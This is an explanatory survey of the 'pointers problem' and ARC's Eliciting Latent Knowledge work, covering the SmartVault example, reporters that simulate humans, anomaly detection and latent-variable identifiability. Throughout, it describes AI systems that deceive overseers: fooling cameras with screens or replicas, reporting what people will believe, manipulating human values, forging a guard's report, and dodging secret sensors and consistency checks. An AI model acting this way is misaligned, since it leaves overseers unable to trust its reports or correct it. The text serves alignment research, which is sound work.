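Describing the AI's possible actions to the person and having her rank those instead of pictures might solve the problem if she were an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and an accurate model. But a real person can't predict all the effects of an action, and her model may be too inaccurate for the task. Some actions may not fit into her model at all, just as someone in the Middle Ages could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

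"Accurate" is also hard to define here. People usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but the person needs accurate estimates of her latent variables. If a latent variable corresponds to nothing in the world, an estimate of it may have nothing to be accurate about.

Another option is for the AI to watch what she does and infer what she values. But her choices reflect only her estimates, and they reveal nothing about things that her choices don't affect. She may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, but nothing she does for them could show how much. (Later proofs give more general reasons why behaviour does not determine values.)

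An AI that plans with the human's model will therefore predict poorly, but the variables her utility depends on may not exist in the AI's own, better model. Improving the AI's model does not solve this, because the designers cannot choose the human's model. Wentworth says that an AI trying to learn her values without any counterpart to her variables is like a program trying to imitate a text-search tool without being able to read text.

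### Demski's five problems

Demski thought readers of Wentworth's article had different views of which problem was the main one. In a January 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, he distinguished five problems.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | What would it mean for people to evaluate options better than they can now? |
| Compressed pointers | How can a small amount of information direct an AI to learn human values? |
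| Identifiability | Can data on what people do single out what they value? |
| Ontology mismatch | How can an AI pursue values that refer to things missing from its own model? |
| Manipulation | What stops the AI from changing people's values to ones that are easier to satisfy? |

Goodhart's law is a background assumption that explains why a roughly correct pointer is not good enough. Demski thought Wentworth's article was mainly about ontology mismatch, with some discussion of amplified values.

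The hidden genocide illustrates the problem of amplified values. Even a perfect simulation of a human judge would not solve it, because a search for worlds that the judge likes would find worlds that look good to a human, whether or not they are good. One proposal is to have AI systems debate each option in front of the judge. This would work best if, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested, every terrible world has a flaw that can be put into words and would make a person reject that world.

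A compressed pointer can be much simpler than the values it points to. An AI could aim to help people get what they value while knowing very little about what that is, much as the detective could refer to Jack the Ripper without knowing who he was.

Decision theorists have proved that an agent's utility function can be identified from its choices, but one problem is that the proofs usually assume a huge number of choices. A well-known theorem by Leonard Savage uses the agent's preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion assignments, most of them nonsensical ones that nobody ever faces.

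Manipulation remains a risk even if the other problems are solved. An AI that is uncertain about a person's values, and can influence them, has a reason to make those values easy to satisfy. One proposal is for the AI to serve her current values, so that it gains nothing by changing her later ones, but its goal would then shift whenever she changed her mind. Another proposal, which Demski tentatively attributes to Armstrong, is for the AI to plan as though its actions could not change her values. In Demski's example of what might go wrong, Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same message from the AI and would react the same way. If the AI's plans treat only Sally as immune to influence, it will prepare for two different reactions, and the plan may make no sense in reality.

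### Depression from both sides

Demski uses depression to explain ontology mismatch. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. One model connects every symptom directly to every other, which takes ten links. Another adds a sixth variable, "depression", and connects it to each symptom, which takes five. The second model is simpler, so a brain is likely to use it. But according to Demski, many psychologists think the symptoms reinforce one another and have no common cause.

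Someone who uses the second model believes there is an extra fact about whether a person is depressed, and she may come to care about that fact in its own right. Suppose she wants to eliminate depression but can't hold the ten-link model in her head, and her AI has only the ten-link model. The AI should be able to treat depression better than she can, but its model doesn't include depression. It could deceive her into believing that depression has been cured. It could also adopt her cruder model, but then it would lose the advantage of its own.

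Wentworth suggested finding the most faithful translation of a person's variables into the AI's, and having the AI serve the translated values. Demski thought this was nearly right, but not quite, because sometimes there is no good translation, and the AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He also saw little reason why the person being helped should want a translation.

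She can't follow the AI's reasoning, but she can watch what it does, learn how it was designed, and form beliefs about whether it is reducing depression. Her model can contain three quantities: how depressed a patient really is, her estimate of this, and the AI's estimate. She wants the AI's estimate to correlate strongly with the real level, including in new circumstances. She shouldn't aim for a correlation between the AI's estimate and her own, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her.

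She can also come to believe that the AI's estimate is better than hers. Demski imagines a practising psychiatrist with a doctorate in psychology, a good grasp of philosophy, and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust the psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory.

Demski therefore proposed that an AI should maximize people's values using models that, according to human beliefs, accurately track what those people care about. This applies to both amplified values and ontology mismatch, because in each case the AI needs a model that is better by human standards. Wentworth liked the proposal and had reached a similar view. The proposal's weakness is that human beliefs about the AI can be mistaken. Until the planner put glass on the pedestal, the designers in the vault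 example sincerely believed that their variable tracked the diamond.

### What to do about the ghosts

Some readers could not see why ghosts were a problem, since nobody has to please ghosts that don't exist. Demski agreed, and made the example harder in two steps. In the first, a society explains nearly all its morality, including honesty and the ban on murdering relatives, as a way to please the ghosts of its ancestors. Even this need not cause trouble, because people's beliefs and values may already determine how they would react to learning that ghosts do not exist. An AI that understood those beliefs and values well enough could work out the reaction and act on it.

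Next, suppose they would not trust their own reaction. They might keep the old rules and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts and keep only things like pleasure and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. They would want to think carefully before choosing, and would not want an AI to treat their first response as what they really valued. Demski considers this the core of ontology mismatch. On his account, a correct dictionary between two models would still leave part of the problem unsolved.

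*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) discusses a similar case, in which an eighteenth-century altruist asks whether animals have souls. A better-informed person could keep translating her answers into his terms, or at some point redirect his questions toward things that exist, such as perhaps the capacity to suffer. Redirecting him would probably not work without a lot of explanation first.

### Translation, or the person's own beliefs

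Demski and Wentworth also disagreed about whose beliefs the AI should use. In a comment on Wentworth's article, Demski argued that the AI should adopt both the person's utility function and her prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence. Her expected utility is an average weighted by her own probabilities, so from her point of view, an AI that uses different ones is maximizing the wrong thing. If the AI is convinced that the moon is made of cheese and she does not trust that belief, it may make plans that she has good reason to reject, even if it has her utility function exactly right.

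This sounds as if it would leave the AI with her ignorance, but Demski replied that nothing is lost. If she has good reason to trust the AI's model, then an AI that starts from her prior will trust it too. Suppose that she gives a new treatment a 10% chance of working, and believes that the AI's medical model reaches the right verdict 95% of the time, whether or not a treatment works. The model's verdict is that the treatment works. By Bayes' rule, the probability on her prior becomes

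$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68$$

If she thought the model was no better than a coin toss, the probability would stay at 10%, as it should given her beliefs.

Many people dislike this idea because human beliefs are often badly wrong. When Demski made a similar proposal in 2018, several commenters wanted the AI to use its own, better concepts. He answered that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the one they have. This is reasonable, but it makes the prior as hard to specify as the values.

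Demski also doubted that anyone could solve the problem by finding a general way to match one model to another. In his view, how to handle a mismatch depends on what the person would want, so she should have a say in it. Wentworth thought a general method probably existed, provided it could report an error when a variable such as "ghost" had no counterpart, instead of returning a wrong match. He expected such errors to be fairly rare because he thought different models of the same world would tend to share many high-level variables. He accepted that no matching method would settle what to do after an error, and that the best solution would also need the kind of theory Demski was after.

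### Kosoy's fixed ontology

In a review of Wentworth's article, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy judged its question important but not very new, because it resembled the one de Blanc had asked about a single agent. She thought the article mainly overlooked that people learn. A person has many hypotheses about the world, each with some probability, rather than one fixed model, so the person's utility function must apply to all of them.

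Kosoy proposed a way for it to do so. The agent has an ontological model with a set of states, an initial state and a reward r for each state. This model is deliberately vague about what happens next. For each state and action, it specifies a set of permitted probability distributions over the next state and observation, instead of a single one. Every hypothesis that the agent considers is a more detailed model with its own states, and comes with a map ι from those states to the states of the ontological model. The hypothesis must start in the right place, and its predictions, once translated by the map, must be among those that the ontological model permits. The reward for a detailed state s is then

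$$R(s) = r(\iota(s))$$

In the vault, for example, the ontological model might have just two states, "diamond here" and "diamond gone", and permit almost any observations in either. A hypothesis about atoms and another about quantum fields can both map onto this model. AIXI-atomic failed because it could consider only universes made of atoms. Kosoy's agent can accept any physics that comes with a suitable map, and it never has to translate its goal from one hypothesis to another.

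The difficulty is that two hypotheses can make the same predictions but have different maps. Suppose a detailed model has separate states for diamond, glass and an empty pedestal. One hypothesis maps the glass state to "diamond gone", and another maps it to "diamond here". No observation can favour either hypothesis, so their relative probability never changes from the prior. Kosoy lists such ambiguities among the open questions. Her earlier article *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* found that an agent can't learn to pursue rewards it does not observe unless the reward function meets certain conditions.

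Still, keeping both maps is safer than choosing one. Let w be the probability of the wrong map. In the vault example, posting a guard scores 0.90 under either map. The glass replica scores 0.50 under the right map and 0.99 under the wrong one, for an average of 0.50 + 0.49w. The planner chooses the replica only if w exceeds about 0.82. If the designers had given the right map even a 20% chance, the planner would have posted the guard, although the threshold could be much lower with another set of plans.

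Kosoy agreed with Demski that, to transfer the person's goal to an AI, the AI should use the person's prior as well as their utility function. But if the person already acts almost optimally by their own prior, it is unclear how an AI with the same prior could do any better. Kosoy answered that the AI has different means of observing and acting from the person, which can include a programmable computer. The computer in effect lets the AI consider more hypotheses than the person can.

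Her model defines precisely how a goal can refer to latent variables before anyone knows the true physics. But the ontological model never changes, so its rewards must already cover whatever the agent might discover. If a person would not know what to value in a world without ghosts, somebody would have to specify the rewards for that world.

### Won't a capable AI understand English?

One commenter on Wentworth's article thought that the problem as he had defined it would largely solve itself, and that the hard part would be making the AI care. The commenter argued that a highly capable AI will know what people mean by their words, so people can find the variable in its model that corresponds to one of their concepts by describing the concept in English.

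Wentworth replied that it is not enough for the AI's model to contain a matching variable. To train the AI to pursue what a person means, its designers must know which variable matches, or have some other way to base the training signal on it.

The commenter compared this to a long conversation with an alien about human happiness, after which both sides agree on what "happiness" refers to but the alien still does not care about it. That seems a very different problem from a child's belief in ghosts, and the commenter found it confusing to call both "the pointers problem". Whether a pointer is good enough would also depend on the listener. One alien might obey any command it understood, while a second would need rewards, a third brain surgery and a fourth thousands of years of selective breeding. If a pointer has to make the listener do what we mean, it amounts to a complete method for aligning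 an AI.

Wentworth answered that each of these methods contains the same smaller task. A command must cover everything the obedient alien would not guess, rewards must go to the right thing, and a surgeon must find the right neurons. He separated this task from other parts of alignment, such as getting a system to follow its specification at all. The distinction is useful, but the commenter had a point about the original definition, which concerned only what corresponds to what. A sentence might be a sufficient pointer for a system that already knew the answer and would follow instructions faithfully.

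Another participant questioned whether the AI would know the answer. "Understanding what I mean" could mean that the AI's concepts refer to the same things as the speaker's, or that the AI is very good at predicting what the speaker will do when she hears or uses certain words. An AI could do the second without the first. For example, it might predict perfectly when the owner of the vault will say "the diamond is safe", including when he is looking at glass.

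A later commenter pointed out that a robot controlled by a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, when asked to pass the butter, passes the butter on the table instead of looking for other butter farther away. The commenter concluded that the problem of telling a machine what we really mean had more or less been solved, even though nobody could state mathematically what "butter" referred to in the model. This is good evidence that a system can learn everyday concepts from human language without anyone writing definitions. But people can easily check whether they have been handed butter, so the example does not test what the system would do if a convincing substitute were easier to supply and nobody could tell the difference.

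### Values without a single utility function

Other critics doubted that people have one set of values to point to. One compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is the true approximation. Similarly, there are many reasonable ways to describe a person as wanting things. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot that he has programmed with a utility function. An observer could describe the robot's goals in various ways by looking at its circuits or its code, but the phrase "the utility function I programmed into it" still refers to one definite thing. The reply works for the robot because somebody wrote its utility function, but the critic had questioned whether people have anything similar.

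The shard view, on which Turner based his proposal for diamonds, also replaces a person's single set of values with many separate influences on her decisions. A commenter on Demski's article applied this to the ghosts. When someone learns that ghosts don't exist, the few influences that depend on them stop affecting her decisions, and the rest, such as the urge to protect her family, continue as before. A mind could conceivably have nearly everything depend on ghosts, but the commenter saw no reason to worry much about that. This seems right about most people and most discoveries, but it is less reassuring if the discovery concerns what a person is, since many influences would depend on that at once.

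The same commenter thought the question should be how to train an AI so that it reliably comes to care about people, in whatever form its model represents them, rather than which utility function a person has. Demski preferred to teach the AI first that its task is to learn human values, because a system that understood this would be easier to correct later. The commenter was not sure that this approach would be easier, because "Do right by humans, whatever 'humans' turns out to refer to" is an unusual thing to value, whereas many people already want others to have plenty of resources and the freedom to use them.

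Demski's strongest reply resembled Yudkowsky's point about the strawberry and the button. He argued that if training is based only on the AI's outputs, an influence that predicts feedback from the AI's teachers never loses to one that tracks what they want.

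## The SmartVault: asking a model whether the diamond is there

If a world model already contains the information that a plan will fool the cameras, its designers may not need to find the right variable themselves. They could train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and discard any plan for which the answer is no. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make such answers honest. The central difficulty is finding the correspondence between an AI's model of the world and a person's, which they considered essentially the same as the pointers problem.

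### A vault that people cannot operate

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond, with sensors and actuators that can stop even sophisticated robbers. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's main part is a predictor, which takes the camera's latest images and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People look at some of these forecasts and judge whether the diamond seems safe. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for the action sequence whose forecast that model scores highest.

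Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search may find one that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that lets a robber put a screen with a picture of the untouched room in front of the camera. Either forecast looks perfect, so the AI may carry out the plan.

Suppose the screen will tear an hour after the robber has gone. To correctly forecast an hour of video that appears to show a safe diamond, followed by a torn screen, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore find it natural to say that the predictor knows about the screen. They don't formally define knowledge, but their informal criteria include whether some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions.

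This argument covers only facts that affect the forecast. Tan and colleagues' image-trained model did not need to represent stiffness. Similarly, if the images will be the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond, the model may have no knowledge of the theft to elicit.

### Two networks and two reporters

The designers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They train it on cases, including clumsy attempts at tampering, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something that people can't follow.

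To see what the reporter might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and arrows, like the one in Wentworth's model of a person, with probabilities for each dependence. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the others. In a very small version of the vault, the two networks might be:

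- **Predictor:** actions → what is at each point in the room → light reaching the lens → image
- **Person:** actions → where the diamond is, and whether the camera is working → image

A direct translator works out the person's variables from the predictor's. It checks what is at each point in the room until it finds the diamond, then sets "where the diamond is" to "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast images from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

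Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond will stay in the vault, and a 0.1% chance that something will make the camera show a diamond regardless. If she sees a diamond on camera and can't tell what the actions did, her probability that it is there becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9999$$

The human simulator will therefore answer "yes", even if the predictor's own variables put the diamond in a robber's bag.

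| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber puts up a screen, and the camera catches it going up | No | No |
| A robber puts up a screen between two frames | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly. They would get the last one wrong, so the designers leave cases like it out of the training data. Both reporters then answer every training question correctly, and even perfect labels don't favor the honest one. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better, as in Yudkowsky's example of the strawberry and the button. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because they thought that careful labelling could make them very rare and that designers could penalize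 only answers that people are sure are wrong.

### Proposal and counterexample

The report looks for a training strategy through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor might work, and a bad reporter that the strategy could then produce. The breaker's case counts only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question that the predictor has the information to answer correctly. The builder can argue that the case is inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely. If the case is consistent, the builder has to propose another strategy.

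Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because a method that works on weaker systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. The game also lets researchers test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. But it doesn't estimate how often a strategy would fail in practice, so researchers using it would reject even a strategy that would work on nearly every real model.

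The game also leaves out unclear questions, such as whether an object an AI has assembled from atoms is really a strawberry, so it does not address Demski's example of a society that bases its morality on ghosts. Christiano and colleagues argue that answers to simple questions might be enough, because an AI that reliably kept people safe would give them time to settle the harder ones. They also mostly set aside predictors that learn or plan on their own. They could not say whether matching the two networks was 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

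### Better labels

One way to favour the direct translator is to include cases that would fool an ordinary observer but that somebody can label correctly. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then say what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong.

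The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons better than any observer but still uses only the human network. It checks all 100 weaknesses and gets every training case right, but it fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people about transistors and whatever else they don't understand. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and competent. They object that training finds whatever predicts well, whether or not anyone can explain it, and that explaining it could take far more computation. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.

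A more speculative strategy searches directly for the changes to the human network that make its predictions as good as possible. People would then use the improved network to label cases. The breaker objects that the best network may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", a problem called ontology mismatch. In that case, people could use the network to predict images but not to say whether the diamond is there.

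These strategies all judge a reporter by its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Christiano and colleagues had already turned to strategies that also look at how the reporter computes its answers.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

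A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. A complexity penalty might therefore favour the translator. But the model of human thinking has a fixed size, while the mapping grows as the predictor's concepts get further from ours.

An appendix illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the simulator only needs a model of how the objects behave. If the objects are large enough, the translator is more complex than the simulator.

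A penalty on computation time has a better chance. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the images. The breaker replies that a lookup could be slow in a network of ten trillion variables, and that the reasoning in the training cases may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more room for hope than the earlier ones, because someone might find training cases that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator.

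The designers could also penalize a reporter for using downstream variables, which are those the predictor computes late. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The simulator's answer depends on whether the screen tears on camera, and the predictor computes the forecast images last.

The breaker imagines a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber takes it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors reporters that use it.

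### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator treats each case separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber, and people believe there is also a 1% chance of camera tampering. The actions repeatedly access one part of the computer's memory. The predictor correctly predicts that this corrupts the camera and raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people see nothing odd in these actions.

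The diamond will now look safe in about half of such cases. A human simulator interprets this using the human network, which assigns equal probability to a successful defence and to tampering. It reports each in about 25% of cases but almost never both, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without this negative correlation. The designers could penalize such suspicious correlations.

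A bad reporter could pass the check by adjusting its answers until the correlation disappears. This requires information about where people's predictions are wrong. The reporter might get that information with little computation from a model only twice the size of the human network, without using the predictor, which might be a trillion times the size. One reader doubted that so small a model would catch most of the errors. Christiano and colleagues also considered their argument far from conclusive, and thought that some consistency check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

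*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also relies on consistency. Its predictor words facts differently from what somebody says, so people can ask for the probability that the diamond is in the vault instead of the probability that a person would say so. The statements it gives as explanations must improve its predictions, and their probabilities must be consistent with each other. The approach covers only knowledge that the model can put into words, whereas ARC was most worried about models whose reasoning has no short verbal explanation.

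If ARC had needed to use a powerful AI on short notice, it would have trained many reporters with different data and penalties and rejected a plan if any of them reported tampering. This approach requires only one reporter to be honest about each problem. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The 2022 prize

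In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC then found a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

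| Proposal | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The reporter hides the information in details that people can't check |
| Limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter can read | It may take fewer variables to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what is needed to answer questions | The most compact summary may describe what people would believe |
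| Change an answer, rerun the predictor from there, and check that its other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the change and makes up answers to fit |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor starts to use a new way of modelling the world, and a human simulator is the easiest addition |

Another family would require the reporter to give similar answers about similar situations. In a series of robberies, for example, the screen might take a second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The translator reports a theft every time, while the simulator suddenly switches to "safe" at the end. It is hard to say which situations are similar. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" greatly changes the world it describes while only slightly changing its state.

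Some entrants proposed training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. ARC replied that the model might instead extrapolate to an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but can still miss some kinds of tampering. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach, telling the model during training how good the evaluator is and asking it during use to meet an ideal evaluator's standard. ARC had also considered labeling evaluator quality, but expected a model to learn what usually goes with each label, which guarantees nothing about a label that never occurred in training.

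Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. ARC saw little reason to expect this in toy versions of the vault, and thought simply training a reporter should work there. The prize therefore showed that a bad reporter is hard to rule out in principle, without showing how likely one is in practice.

### More sensors, or secret ones

An owner might prefer to install more cameras, have them watch one another, and send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues thought many independent sensors were a sensible precaution, but considered it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI could find ways around them. A sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools all the sensors, or incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

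Some readers suggested keeping a few sensors out of the AI's objective. The predictor would still forecast their readings, but the planner would gain nothing by fooling those sensors. If the forecast for a secret camera disagreed with the forecasts for the other sensors, the owner would know that the plan involved tampering.

A secret camera could catch a careless planner, but a screen placed far from the main camera might block the secret one too, and a counterfeit diamond could fool every camera in the room. A thief, unlike the planner, has a reason to fool them all. The check also gets weaker with use, because if the designers adjust the system each time the secret camera exposes tampering, they may end up with a system that tampers in ways the camera doesn't catch. One commenter recommended treating secret sensors as a last line of defence that should never be triggered.

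### Safe for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's favourite idea in its 2021 report was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. By the end of 2022, it had developed this into a strategy that does not need a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond, and flagging any forecast made for a different reason.

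In trusted cases, the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a replica, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as abnormal. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but in this case a large disturbance happened to put identical atoms in the same positions.

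The designers don't need to know which reasons are bad. They only need to be confident that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. If reason k accounts for a share p_k, then a set S of reasons could be the complete set of good ones if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_k p_k$$

The system flags a new forecast if any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of trusted cases fails to explain the forecast. For example, suppose the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it in 94.99% of trusted cases, because the vault stopped a robber in 5%, and because of tampering in 0.01%. If ε is 0.1%, a set must explain at least 99.9% of cases. The reasons other than tampering explain 99.99%, so the system flags tampering. The reasons other than stopped robberies explain only 95%, so the system accepts stopped robberies.

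Now suppose the vault stopped a robber in only 0.05% of trusted cases. The system can leave these out and still cover 99.95% of trusted cases, so it flags a clever new defence just as it flags tampering. ARC considered such false alarms a severe problem, because the point of using a powerful AI is to find defences that nobody has thought of.

A second sensor might help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond still affects both the camera and the plate in the usual way. A robber who tampers with both sensors makes them agree for some other reason. The system could therefore accept a new reason for the diamond being safe, but not for the sensors agreeing. With only one sensor, it could not tell which link in the chain of causes the designers meant. ARC put the idea on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

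The most basic difficulty was that nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation" for a neural network, and even with one, finding the explanations might be too hard. ARC suggested easier tests, such as detecting when a network's output comes from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it. It also described a simulated vault with movable rocks, two cameras and a pressure plate. Researchers later built a dataset of vaults written in code.

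### Where the work stands in 2026

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) that some facts about a model have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack" because it does in the data. If an explanation can include that fact without explaining it, it might also include the model's good behavior without explaining it, and then it could not reveal that the model behaves well only during training. Matolcsi also saw no way for a limited explanation to cover such deception without wasting its capacity on details that don't matter.

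In a 2026 reply, Christiano wrote that ARC now takes only facts about the data as given and aims to explain everything the network computes. ARC hopes to find one explanation for a whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network. He considered this plan bolder and easier to prove wrong than the 2025 plan. The new plan answers the objection about "Barack", but only by making the explanations much harder to find. Another ARC researcher still counted false alarms among the most serious objections to the vault strategy.

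Christiano had by then returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he describes a plan to explain why a network behaves well in training, predict when it will stop, and use the predictions to train it better. The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months. He still expects explanations to help designers define objectives by what normally causes a sensor reading, as the vault requires. ARC has done little recent work on that step because it does not yet know how to find the explanations.

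## When two different models must share a variable

Wentworth thought there was probably a general way to match one model's variables to another's, because he expected different models of the same world to share many high-level variables. Statisticians have long had a reason to doubt this, since two models can make exactly the same predictions using different latent variables, and then no amount of data will favour one over the other.

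### Same predictions, different variables

Suppose a model describes pictures of stones with two latent variables, size z₁ and brightness z₂. Each follows a standard normal distribution, they are independent, and every pixel is a weighted sum of the two plus noise. A second model uses these variables instead:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The second model's variables are also independent and normally distributed, so with suitable weights it gives every picture the same probability as the first model. The two models differ only by a 45-degree rotation of the axes. But a planner that maximizes the first variable would look for large stones under one model, and for stones that are both large and bright under the other.

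*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces this ambiguity to factor analysis, a much older statistical method, and explains that it disappears if the latent variables are independent and not normally distributed. For example, if size and brightness are spread evenly between fixed limits, the stones fill a square on a graph. On the rotated axes the square stands on one corner, so u₂ must be close to zero when u₁ is extreme. The rotated variables are therefore not independent, which rules them out. Independent component analysis uses this to recover latent variables.

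The method fails if the pixels can be an arbitrary nonlinear function of the latent variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a standard construction that stretches each variable until it has a normal distribution, rotates the pair, and undoes the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of size and brightness. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent, continuous latent variables has infinitely many such replacements, in which every new variable depends on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate the underlying factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter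 more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) lists several about time, for example that each latent variable's present value depends on its past, and generalizes them to any additional observed quantity that affects the latent variables. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), this quantity could be a class label or an experimental condition. If the latent variables' distribution varies enough with this quantity, the data determine the variables, except for their order and the scale on which each is measured. Another approach assumes that each latent variable affects only some of the observables. The 2022 proof for that approach also requires that the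 observables determine the latent variables, which they don't do in the vault when glass and diamond look the same.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a narrower question. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. When can Alice be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses? If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers.

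Their answer is that her variable Λ must meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. The second condition is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out Λ:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

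H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. ε is zero if the condition holds exactly. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer in either half of the container gives nearly the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the positions of the molecules in one half from the positions of those in the other.

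The central theorem is that if one variable mediates between the parts and another is redundant across them, the redundant variable must be a function of the mediator. The proof is short in the exact case. Once the mediator's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The redundant variable can be computed from either one alone, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant, so the redundant variable has just one possible value for each value of the mediator.

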